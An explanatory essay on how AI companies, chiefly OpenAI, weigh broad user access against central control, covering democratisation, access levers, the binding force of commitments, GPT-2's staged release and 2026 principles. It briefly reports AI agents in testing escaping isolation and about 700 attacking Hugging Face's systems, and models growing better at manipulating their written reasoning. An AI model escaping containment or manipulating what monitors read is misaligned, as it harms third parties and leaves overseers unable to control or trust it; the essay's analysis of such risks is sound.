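# Central control and user empowerment in AI companies: how the trade-off is justified, enforced and reviewed

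## What do AI companies mean by empowerment, democratisation and control?

Some companies that develop advanced AI promise to make it available to everyone, but also keep the power to decide who may use it, for what and when. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, acknowledged in April 2026 that the promise and the power can conflict. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that he could imagine periods when the company would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Empowerment here means giving people wide access to capable AI and wide freedom in how they use it. Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm done with or by AI.

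The company would make the trade, but users would give up the empowerment, so it matters who decides, on what evidence, and who can object. Altman's "we" does not identify a person or committee. He promises caution under uncertainty and looser constraints as more is known, but sets no threshold for either. He also invites criticism of every decision and promises to explain when, how and why the principles change. A user who lost access could therefore expect an explanation and could complain in public, but would have nobody to appeal to.

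The word "resilience" also leaves open how large the sacrifice would be. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and his colleague Jakub Pachocki compare AI resilience to the safety measures societies built around the car, such as seatbelts, traffic laws, crash testing and drivers' licences. Some of these restrict people more than others, since licensing keeps some people from driving and seatbelts don't. Altman and Pachocki also argue that widely shared power makes societies more resilient, which would mean that empowerment and resilience mostly rise together, but the April sentence is about the times when they don't.

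### Four meanings of democratisation

OpenAI also promises "democratization", and Altman uses the word both for giving everyone access to AI and for making key decisions about it through democratic processes. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, had already found AI companies using it for four different aims:

- Democratisation of use means that more people can use AI. Microsoft's stated plan to put AI into every application, on any device, is an example.
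- Democratisation of development means that more people help to design and build it. Over about a year, more than 1,000 volunteers built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, in a project that the startup Hugging Face coordinated and the French government helped to pay for.
- Democratisation of profits means spreading the money that AI companies make. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns at 100 times the value of their original holding, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes how ordinary shares replaced the cap in October 2025. The nonprofit kept a stake in the company.
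- Democratisation of governance means that the people whom AI affects have more influence over how companies build, share and restrict it. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company asked over 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave, and changed some of its rules where they disagreed with it.

A company can give more people access to its AI while giving fewer people a say in how it is governed. For example, a developer might make its model free everywhere and, in the same month, scrap the public consultation through which it had revised the model's rules.

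Growth alone can have a milder effect of the same kind. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), under the October 2026 version OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users steer the model within whatever room is left. Every new user therefore comes under rules that OpenAI wrote. The survey of 1,000 people gives the public a little influence over these rules, but OpenAI ran it and decided what to change in response. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes comparable exercises at Meta and Anthropic as initial steps, and sets out a scale of "democracy levels" for judging how much further a company has to go.

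Some developers release open weights, the numerical parameters that let others run and change a model without the developer. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* objects that this gives the public a corporate product but no power over the data, the computing infrastructure or the decisions about deployment. That seems right about governance, but it understates what researchers gain from being able to examine how a model works. Altman's principles do not go as far as open weights. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that his alternative to power in a few companies is access for end users, not competition among many providers.

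The conflict can also run the other way, because a public with real influence might choose to restrict access. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for drug discovery. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would benefit much from using it, and a malicious user could use it to find new toxins. A licensed group could run the tool while everyone still had access to the medicines. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence over the other three aims, since wider use, development or profit-sharing is worthwhile only if the people it affects want it. They would prefer companies to say "broad accessibility" when they only mean "available to everyone".

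If they are right, restricting a model can be consistent with democratisation, as long as the public had a real say in the choice. An order from an elected government does not guarantee that the public had such a say. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers that the Trump administration had approved. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI had not named the customers and that the government had not finished its framework for vetting models (*OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). In *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, Combs (2026) quotes John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, who complained of a few people controlling the technology "without democratic transparency and accountability".

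### Three things called control

"Control" also has several meanings. It can mean control over access, which is deciding who may use a model, for what and when. This is central control when a small body, such as a company or a government office, makes those decisions. It can also mean control over decisions about AI, such as how much risk is acceptable or when a model is ready for release. The same body often has both kinds of control, but not always. For example, a legislature could write the rules for access and leave a company to check customers' documents. Human control of AI is different from both and means people's ability to direct, correct and stop AI systems.

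OpenAI's most recent writing stresses human control of AI. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. "People" is a broad term here, so human control includes both a system that reliably obeys five executives and one that obeys an electorate.

An argument for human control of AI does not by itself support central control over access, because a company can lose control of AI it is running itself. This happened in OpenAI's worst known accident, which the company disclosed in July 2026. AI agents it was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, recounts that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and around 700 joined the attack.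 Limits on customers would not have stopped them, because OpenAI was running the agents in its own evaluations.

Conversely, a developer might build a model that always stops when told to, and people might still use it to write malware. Such misuse would be a reason to consider restricting access, but that reason needs its own evidence.

Getting from "people must be able to stop AI" to "this company should decide who uses it" takes at least three more premises. The first is that wide access makes a loss of human control more likely. This is plausible for open weights because, as Truthout notes, people with enough skill and computing power can remove a model's safeguards, and nobody can then retrieve or patch every copy. The second is that the restriction would do more good than harm. The third is that the company is the right body to impose it, and the dangers of runaway AI are irrelevant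 to that. OpenAI itself says society must answer the question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

Altman has also treated the dangers as separate. In a post of 14 September 2026, which Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises, he warned both of humans losing control of the future to AI and of power concentrating in a single person or company. A remedy for one could make the other worse. Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but was giving his own views, tries to address both in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026). He accepts that a small class of serious risks requires collective action, wants that action to be as narrow and modest as possible, and rejects both radical decentralisation and rule by one company or an oligopoly.

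### The levers a developer holds

A developer that wants to restrict its models can do so in several ways, some much easier to undo than others.

- Keeping weights private. The developer can publish them whenever it likes, but it cannot take them back afterwards. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers and others it had approved case by case, and within a week somebody had leaked them. OpenAI's early reluctance over the weights of GPT-2 was reversible, and Altman now calls the worry misplaced.
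- Vetting users, also known as trusted access. A developer can lengthen or shorten its list of approved users at short notice. Banker's *OpenAI увеличава сигурността около AI моделите с нов процес на верификация* (2025), from the Bulgarian business press, described an identity check that OpenAI was introducing for organisations that wanted certain future models. It required a government-issued document, which could vouch for only one organisation every 90 days, and not every organisation was eligible. Access can also end after a model is out. In June 2026 Anthropic took its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after their public release, to comply with a government directive against use by foreign nationals.
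- Refusing requests. The developer can change what a model refuses by retraining it or rewriting its instructions. In explaining its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI describes a chain of command in which the model follows instructions from the company, then developers, then users. A user at the bottom of that chain can't lift a refusal that OpenAI has fixed at the top.
- Monitoring use. The developer can stop at any time, but stopping does not undo what it has already learned about its users. They have to trust it to delete the records.
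- Delaying release. A delay ends when the model comes out, though the lost time is gone for good. That time may be useful. Seger and colleagues note that a staged release lets society adapt and strengthen vulnerable systems before the next, more powerful version arrives.
- Limiting capability. If the developer already has a stronger model and sells a weaker one, it can reverse the choice quickly. If it stopped training, catching up takes longer. OpenAI reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at a real competitive cost. This may be the hardest restriction for users to contest, since nobody can try out a model that does not exist.

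The developer can lift any of these restrictions later, whereas nobody can recall published weights. That is a fair reason to start cautiously when evidence is limited. But only the developer can reverse the restrictions. A hospital or small software firm that loses access has to rely on whatever the developer has promised about when and why it will impose them.

### How binding a promise can be

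How far such a promise can be relied on depends on who can change it and who can enforce it, which in turn depends on the company's legal form. A nonprofit has no owners and must use its money for its stated purpose. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its founding document. An attorney general is a state's chief law officer, and in California the office also supervises charities and protects their assets. Because a nonprofit controls OpenAI's PBC, the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is registered, reviewed its restructuring in 2025.

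OpenAI published its April 2026 principles as a blog post, which is a weak form of promise because the company can replace it at any time. Euronews (2026) compared the principles with the company's 2018 Charter and found that the newer text puts more of the work of adapting to AI on society.

A safety framework, a developer's published set of rules linking levels of model capability to required safeguards, binds a company a little more because the rules are specific enough for outsiders to catch the company breaking them. Unless a law backs the framework, the only penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, is supposed to be reviewed at least once a year. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not updated the document for 17 months and that it no longer matched the company's structure.

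The corporate charter, which comes next, is the certificate of incorporation that a company files with the state. (The 2018 "OpenAI Charter" is instead a statement of principles on a website.) Changing a certificate takes formal steps, and OpenAI's PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to alter the article that states its mission. Enforcement is weak, because under the Delaware Code directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. Only shareholders can sue over the balance that directors strike, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Even then, the directors will normally have met their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it.

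When a company makes a promise in a contract with a public authority, it can't rewrite that promise on its own. In October 2025 OpenAI made commitments to California's attorney general, who agreed in return not to object to the company's restructuring. Under the memorandum between the attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit (California Attorney General, 2025), disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Delaware's attorney general also obtained conditions, including advance notice of significant governance changes (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). But a contract binds a company only to what its wording covers. The California memorandum has OpenAI's public benefit corporation "publish" the OpenAI Charter, which critics read as a duty to adopt it.

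California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers large developers of frontier models, the general AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The law requires these developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Another firm, Steptoe, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. That is small compared with OpenAI's finances. Not For Private Gain values the nonprofit's stake alone at close to $200 billion.

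This ranking measures how binding commitments are, not what they require. California's SB 53 makes a developer answerable for breaking its own framework, but the developer still writes that framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as the one that counts under SB 53. The older Preparedness Framework stayed in place, and OpenAI (2026) says it includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". One of them, according to Not For Private Gain, is a commitment to stop developing a model further once it reaches a critical level of capability in areas such as biology or cyberattack. The newer framework has no such commitment, so OpenAI can withdraw this stricter promise more easily than those in the newer framework.

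## How did OpenAI's promise of broad empowerment come to allow for central control?

OpenAI's promise to spread AI widely has had an exception for safety since the company launched. At first the exception mainly covered what its researchers would publish. By the end of 2026 it also covered which models people could use and how capable the company would let those models become. OpenAI has sometimes proposed that outsiders decide when the exception applies, but it has mostly decided for itself.

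### The exception in the founding promise

OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Its founders wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the statement that day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same wording. The copy now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) ends at "as possible", without "safely". Anyone who read only that copy would think that the founders had promised distribution without conditions, and that every later restriction reversed that promise.

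Before OpenAI opened, its plans already included a small body with the power to withhold AI, but the founders did not say in public who would judge what was safe. Emails that came out in Musk's later lawsuit against the company show that they had discussed it in private. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that five people, including the two of them, decide how to use the technology when it wasn't obvious what the good of the world required. In November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity.

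Yet Altman also saw empowerment as a way to make AI safe. In the same June email, he called AI for individual empowerment "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". His co-founder Greg Brockman gave the reasoning the following March, in a draft reply to a magazine's fact-checker. He wrote that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. He added that it might still be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

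Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, had made the case for withholding research in a January 2016 email responding to an article that criticised the company's openness. He argued that if AI improves abruptly once it reaches a certain level, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that the "Open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from "the fruits of AI after its built". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to show that Musk had never understood the mission as a duty to open-source artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can.

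In the same email as his point about safety, Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". Openness was therefore partly a way to attract researchers, and OpenAI could expect to need it less as it grew.

Sutskever's definition also changed what OpenAI would distribute, from AI itself in the launch statement to the fruits of AI. A company can keep a promise to share the fruits while one laboratory builds and runs everything, so it gives up democratisation of development but keeps democratisation of use or profits. OpenAI's public wording changed in the same way. In its official filings for 2016 and 2017, it wrote of distributing AI's "benefits" as widely and evenly as possible, according to a review by Fortune (2026).

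OpenAI stated the exception publicly on an early version of its "About" page, from when it had 60 researchers and engineers. It promised never to keep information private for private benefit, but it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns".

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It was still publishing most of its research, but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. OpenAI also restricted itself by promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would work out the details case by case,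 and the Charter gave no outsider a say in whether a rival qualified.

### GPT-2, the first restriction

OpenAI first used the exception on a prominent model in February 2019. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The company withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, and released a version less than a tenth of the size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, and cited the Charter's sentence about publishing less.

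They also called the decision an experiment, said they weren't sure it was right, and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. They hoped that fewer groups would do so at first, which would give people time to discuss the consequences. They promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

Many academic researchers doubted OpenAI's claim that its model was too risky to release. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, writes that some suspected a publicity stunt because OpenAI let selected news outlets try a demonstration of the model.

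In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. It published a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger versions with partners in AI and security. It said it had considered factors including how easily people could use each size to write coherent text, how soon others would build something similar, and evidence of real-world use. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report of August 2019, explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. In a six-month review, OpenAI listed other developers that had also held back large models. Hugging Face had decided against releasing the large GPT-2, and the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had kept back the large versions of GROVER, a similar model.

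OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, with the findings that had informed the decision:

- Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from models of different sizes. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the medium one. OpenAI concluded that the last step up in size added little.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They did it for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadist Islamism.
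- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too unreliable to use alone.
- OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

OpenAI alone decided when each version would come out. But it set a date for public discussion of the restriction and published a list of considerations, outsiders tested the model, and the restriction ended after nine months. This way of exercising central control compares well with anything the company has promised since.

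OpenAI has since described the episode less favourably, using GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025). It linked this caution to an old belief that AGI would arrive in a single leap, so the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems as if they were dangerous. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had worked on the release and disagreed. Nolan reports him saying that "none of it" rested on that belief and that the gradual release matched the company's current approach. He worried that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

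The 2019 announcement supports Brundage's account of the motives. In it, OpenAI expressed concern about fake news, impersonation and spam, and did not mention a leap to AGI. His account is weaker if he means that OpenAI planned a gradual release from the start, because the company announced the stages only in May. MIT Technology Review described this at the time as a revision of OpenAI's stance.

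Altman gave another version in April 2026. He calls the concern about GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry", but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its strategy of releasing models gradually and learning from how people use them. Both claims could be true, since a false alarm can lead to a useful procedure. But the 2019 evidence doesn't establish that the worry was misplaced. Nine months without serious misuse of a partly withheld model can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. Better evidence would come from the years in which anyone could download the full model, but Altman cites none.

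### A proposal to let others decide

By 2023 OpenAI's leaders were worried about far more capable AI systems and proposed that a body outside the company should have the power to restrict them. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, calls for an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The authority could inspect systems above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. The leading developers might also agree to limit how fast capability grew each year. Companies and open-source projects could build models below the threshold without licences or audits.

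The three also wrote that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems", and that users should have a lot of control within those bounds. This is democratisation of governance, which goes further than OpenAI's other promises because it would take that decision away from the company. In another essay that year, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI backed independent audits before release and public standards for when to stop a training run.

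The authors admitted they did not know how to design the democratic mechanism. As a first step, they suggested companies voluntarily adopt some of the rules an international authority might one day impose. That left OpenAI to apply the exception itself until such an authority existed, and there was no deadline for creating one.

### The five principles of April 2026

Altman set out five principles in *Our principles* on 26 April 2026. The sentence about trading away empowerment appears under the last one, but the earlier ones already give OpenAI considerable freedom to restrict its models.

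Under the first principle, democratisation, Altman wants key decisions about AI to be "not just made by AI labs". The word "just" leaves the labs a share of the decisions, but he does not say how large.

Under the second, empowerment, OpenAI will allow users "as much as we reasonably can" while minimising harm. Altman counts not only catastrophes as harm, but also "local harms" and "corrosive societal effects". That scope is much broader than that of the 2023 proposal, which aimed at existential risk and would have left countries to decide what an AI may say. For example, OpenAI could restrict a companion chatbot that it thought was making people lonely, without invoking resilience.

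The third principle, universal prosperity, is that everyone should be able to have an excellent life. Altman uses it to defend OpenAI's enormous purchases of computing power and its data centres around the world, which he says will make AI cheaper. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) notes that this expansion can seem to contradict a decentralised future, since people may get wide access to AI while a few companies own the machines it runs on.

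Resilience is fourth on Altman's list. His examples are using AI to secure critical software and building defences that work against any pathogen, in case AI makes new ones easier to create. He also expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". Such periods would slow OpenAI's development, which is different from taking existing models away from users.

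The fifth principle, adaptability, means that OpenAI will revise its positions as it learns. Altman gives trading empowerment for resilience as an example of a change in the principles, so his promise to explain such changes should cover a general shift towards restriction. The promise less clearly covers a decision to withhold one model from one group of customers, because OpenAI could treat that as an ordinary application of the second principle. Altman does not say what would trigger the trade, how long it could last or who would review it. He is "quite confident" that universal prosperity will remain important, but does not say the same about empowerment.

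OpenAI's 2018 Charter was still on its website in June 2026, including the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it. The promise is missing from Altman's post, and some press coverage presented the principles as a replacement for the Charter. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* wrongly reported that OpenAI had removed the promise. The campaign group Not For Private Gain lists the promise and the rest of the Charter as having survived the 2025 restructuring, and OpenAI's agreement with California also covers the Charter.

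ChatAI is right that the emphasis has changed. By its count, the Charter mentions AGI twelve times and the new April principles mention it twice. TechRadar also noticed that talk of deploying AI broadly had replaced talk of AGI. Because both documents are in force, it is unclear what OpenAI would do if a careful rival pulled ahead. Under the Charter it should stop competing, but the principles mention only collaboration, and Altman does not explain how the two fit together.

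### The September pause and the new Model Spec

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *An Alien Mind* that the company might have to hold back its own research (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out while working on a problem. This was becoming less dependable because newer models could do more without written reasoning and were getting better at manipulating what they wrote. He concluded that no lab had solved these problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

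Pachocki said that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". He also wanted widely mandated safety bars that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until those bars existed. Giving everyone a personal AGI was the third of three aims he listed for OpenAI. He called the first, getting safely through the next period of AI progress, "by far the most urgent".

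In the same essay, Pachocki says the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is to build defences against other people's AI. OpenAI could therefore cite resilience as a reason to pursue either more capability or less.

That same month, by its own account, OpenAI paused training and evaluation. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company gave safety and security work as the reason. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models after their leaders called for a slower pace. Both accounts can be true, because a company can release a finished model while it pauses work on the next one. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it was willing to give up some of its lead. But pausing work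 on future models takes nothing from people who use the current ones, so the pause is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat users in the trade-off that Altman described in April.

On 29 October OpenAI revised its Model Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists the five values OpenAI reorganised it around: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In Infobae's example, a model helping someone compare job offers may remember that they like predictable hours, provided it shows them this assumption and lets them correct it.

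The update to OpenAI's Model Spec gave users little new power over the rules. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same. The update did let users override one rule, which covers controlling and communicating the side effects of a model's work.

### From a trade-off to a condition

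Altman and Brockman changed the argument for limits on 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI now says its belief in human empowerment and human control is "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on superintelligence. It proposes two rules. The first would limit how smart AI becomes relative to people, though the limits could change over time. The second would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one yardstick for these thresholds. According to NDTV Profit, the company said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

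In April, Altman wrote about empowerment and resilience as two goods that can compete. On that view, a restriction is a real loss to the people it affects, and whoever imposes it should show that the added safety justifies it. Altman also wrote of "periods", which suggests that the restriction would be temporary. In November, he and Brockman presented limits as something that empowerment depends on. On this view, people who have lost control of the future to AI are not empowered, even if they have excellent chatbots, so a limit that prevents this takes away nothing they could have kept.

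This makes a restriction harder to argue against. Suppose OpenAI decides not to build a model that would speed up a chemist's work on new medicines. In April's terms, the chemist could reply that patients will lose more than society gains in safety. In November's terms, OpenAI could answer that without the limit, she and the patients would eventually have no say in anything.

But the November argument supports fewer kinds of restriction. It is about how capable AI should become relative to people in general, and a limit on that would bind OpenAI as well as its customers. It doesn't justify letting a bank use an existing model while refusing it to the chemist. The meaning of "empowerment" has also shifted, from what each person can do with AI to what people can still decide together. If OpenAI defended an ordinary access restriction by saying that people must remain in control, it would be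 misapplying an argument about superintelligence.

The limits also have no fixed level. In a post on X that NDTV Profit reproduces, Altman said they could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow". He did not say whose confidence would count. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". His criticism is too dismissive of the second rule, since a test of safeguards could stop a developer if someone else judged the results, but it is close to the truth if developers judge their own.

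### Learning from evidence or keeping options open?

OpenAI's leaders present these changes as learning. Altman says nobody can predict how AI will develop, so a responsible company releases models carefully, watches what happens and updates its positions. Pachocki gives the best example, because he names a safety method that OpenAI had bet on, reports that it is getting weaker and draws a conclusion that goes against the company's interests.

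Others think OpenAI's language fits whatever the company wants to do. The Decoder says the April principles also serve as a justification for business decisions, and points out that in the fifth, OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to change course. Two academics had made similar criticisms of the March 2025 post. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be justifying in advance actions that might not meet its earlier safety standards. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called the post "marketing" and an excuse to release products without proper testing.

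OpenAI's founding texts included a safety exception from the first day. This weakens one version of the sceptical case, in which the company first promised AI to everyone without conditions and later betrayed the promise. Sutskever argued for less openness within a month of the launch, before OpenAI had a powerful model, so it is also harder to claim that the company learned from experience that restrictions were needed.

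OpenAI did learn some more specific things. In 2019 it learned how convincing people found GPT-2's text and how well a detector could spot it, and by 2026 it knew that its models' written reasoning was becoming a worse guide to their behaviour. These findings are good reasons to change a release plan or slow down research, but they don't explain why Altman's April principles lack the kind of trigger in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, or a date for public discussion like the one it set for GPT-2 in 2019. The sceptics explain that omission better, because a company that wants to keep its options open has little reason to set a date or a trigger.

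## Are the arguments for central control sound?

OpenAI has not said what would make it trade away user empowerment, but it could use five general arguments for letting a small body decide who may use powerful AI. Each supports some restriction, but most support only a narrow one, or rules that bind every developer, rather than broad discretion for a single company.

### Abilities that let one person harm many

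The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that they do. Applied to AI, his reasoning goes like this:

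1. Some technology may be so destructive and so easy to use that one person could kill a great many others.
2. In a large population, a few people would use it, even at a high cost to themselves.
3. The threat of punishment would not deter them, so somebody has to stop them in advance.
4. A frontier model could supply the skill that most would-be attackers lack.
5. So a small body should decide who may use the model's most dangerous abilities.

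Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence. In a world of eight billion, that would be over 8,000 people.

His full hypothesis, which is more ambitious, is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes, no global body can reliably solve problems between states, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

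The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom's general remedy shows why someone might worry, since states would have to watch everybody all the time to protect against every such invention. He imagines everyone wearing a neck tag with cameras and microphones, which would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 a person per year. He admits that such surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure.

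But a defender of central control doesn't need the general remedy. Bostrom also suggests targeted measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. A developer that runs a model on its own servers and refuses certain requests about pathogens does something similar. To justify this, the developer needs to show that the ability is dangerous, that the model adds a lot to what people could do without it, and that they can't get the same help elsewhere.

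The last of these is the hardest for a single company. Bostrom writes that one actor being more cautious would do "basically nothing" against this type of danger. If three other companies offer the same help with pathogens, OpenAI's refusal inconveniences its own customers and barely slows an attacker. His argument therefore gives OpenAI a good reason to want a rule for all developers, but a much weaker reason to restrict its own model when rivals' models are equally capable.

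### The least cautious developer decides

In 1859 an Australian landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two rabbits because he thought they could do little harm. Many others could have done so and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the case to illustrate a general problem. When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgment, the most optimistic person decides for all of them, even if nobody is selfish or reckless.

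Their model can describe developers deciding whether to release a dangerous ability. Each of N developers estimates the value of the release to society, and each estimate is the true value plus a random error. A developer releases the ability if its estimate is above zero. If p is the chance that one developer mistakes a harmful release for a good one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

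Suppose the true value of releasing the ability is −1 and the errors in developers' estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would then mistakenly release it about 16% of the time. With four developers, the chance that at least one releases it is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The argument's conclusion is that developers should not each decide for themselves.

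This is a good argument for taking the decision out of individual hands, but it doesn't particularly favour a single controller. If five developers each decide alone, the chance of a harmful release is 58%. If only one of them decides, it falls to 16%. If all five vote and release requires a majority, it falls to about 3%, because most of them would have to make the same mistake. The 3% figure assumes that their errors are independent. Five executives who read the same internal test results and report to the same chief executive would do much worse.

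Giving too many bodies a veto causes the opposite problem, where good releases are blocked. If a release has a value of +1 and three bodies can each block it, there is a 40% chance that at least one wrongly does. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution. If a company, a government office and an outside evaluator must all approve each model, they could block useful models quite often.

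A LessWrong essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that many people in history were right to act alone, such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that the world might not be better off if everyone had always followed the group. They answer that the curse can be real and still have done good, if other pressures were holding back independent action too strongly. Such excessive restraint seems unlikely at AI companies, which earn money by releasing models. The model of the curse also assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good, so a profit motive would make harmful releases more likely than these figures suggest. The essay itself accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution.

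Developers could also counter the curse without a central body if each kept a margin of safety, releasing only when its estimate of the value was well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when the true value is as uncertain as each estimate of it, the best margin is 0.54 for two developers and 1 for four. But every developer would have to know roughly how many others faced the same choice, and would have to keep to its margin even when a competitor didn't. An industry-wide rule therefore has an advantage over voluntary margins. A company that only vets its own customers leaves the curse in place, since any other developer can still go ahead.

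### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer should wait to publish weights when the evidence is poor but likely to improve, because it can publish them later but never recall them. Bostrom makes the same point about inventions in general: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent."

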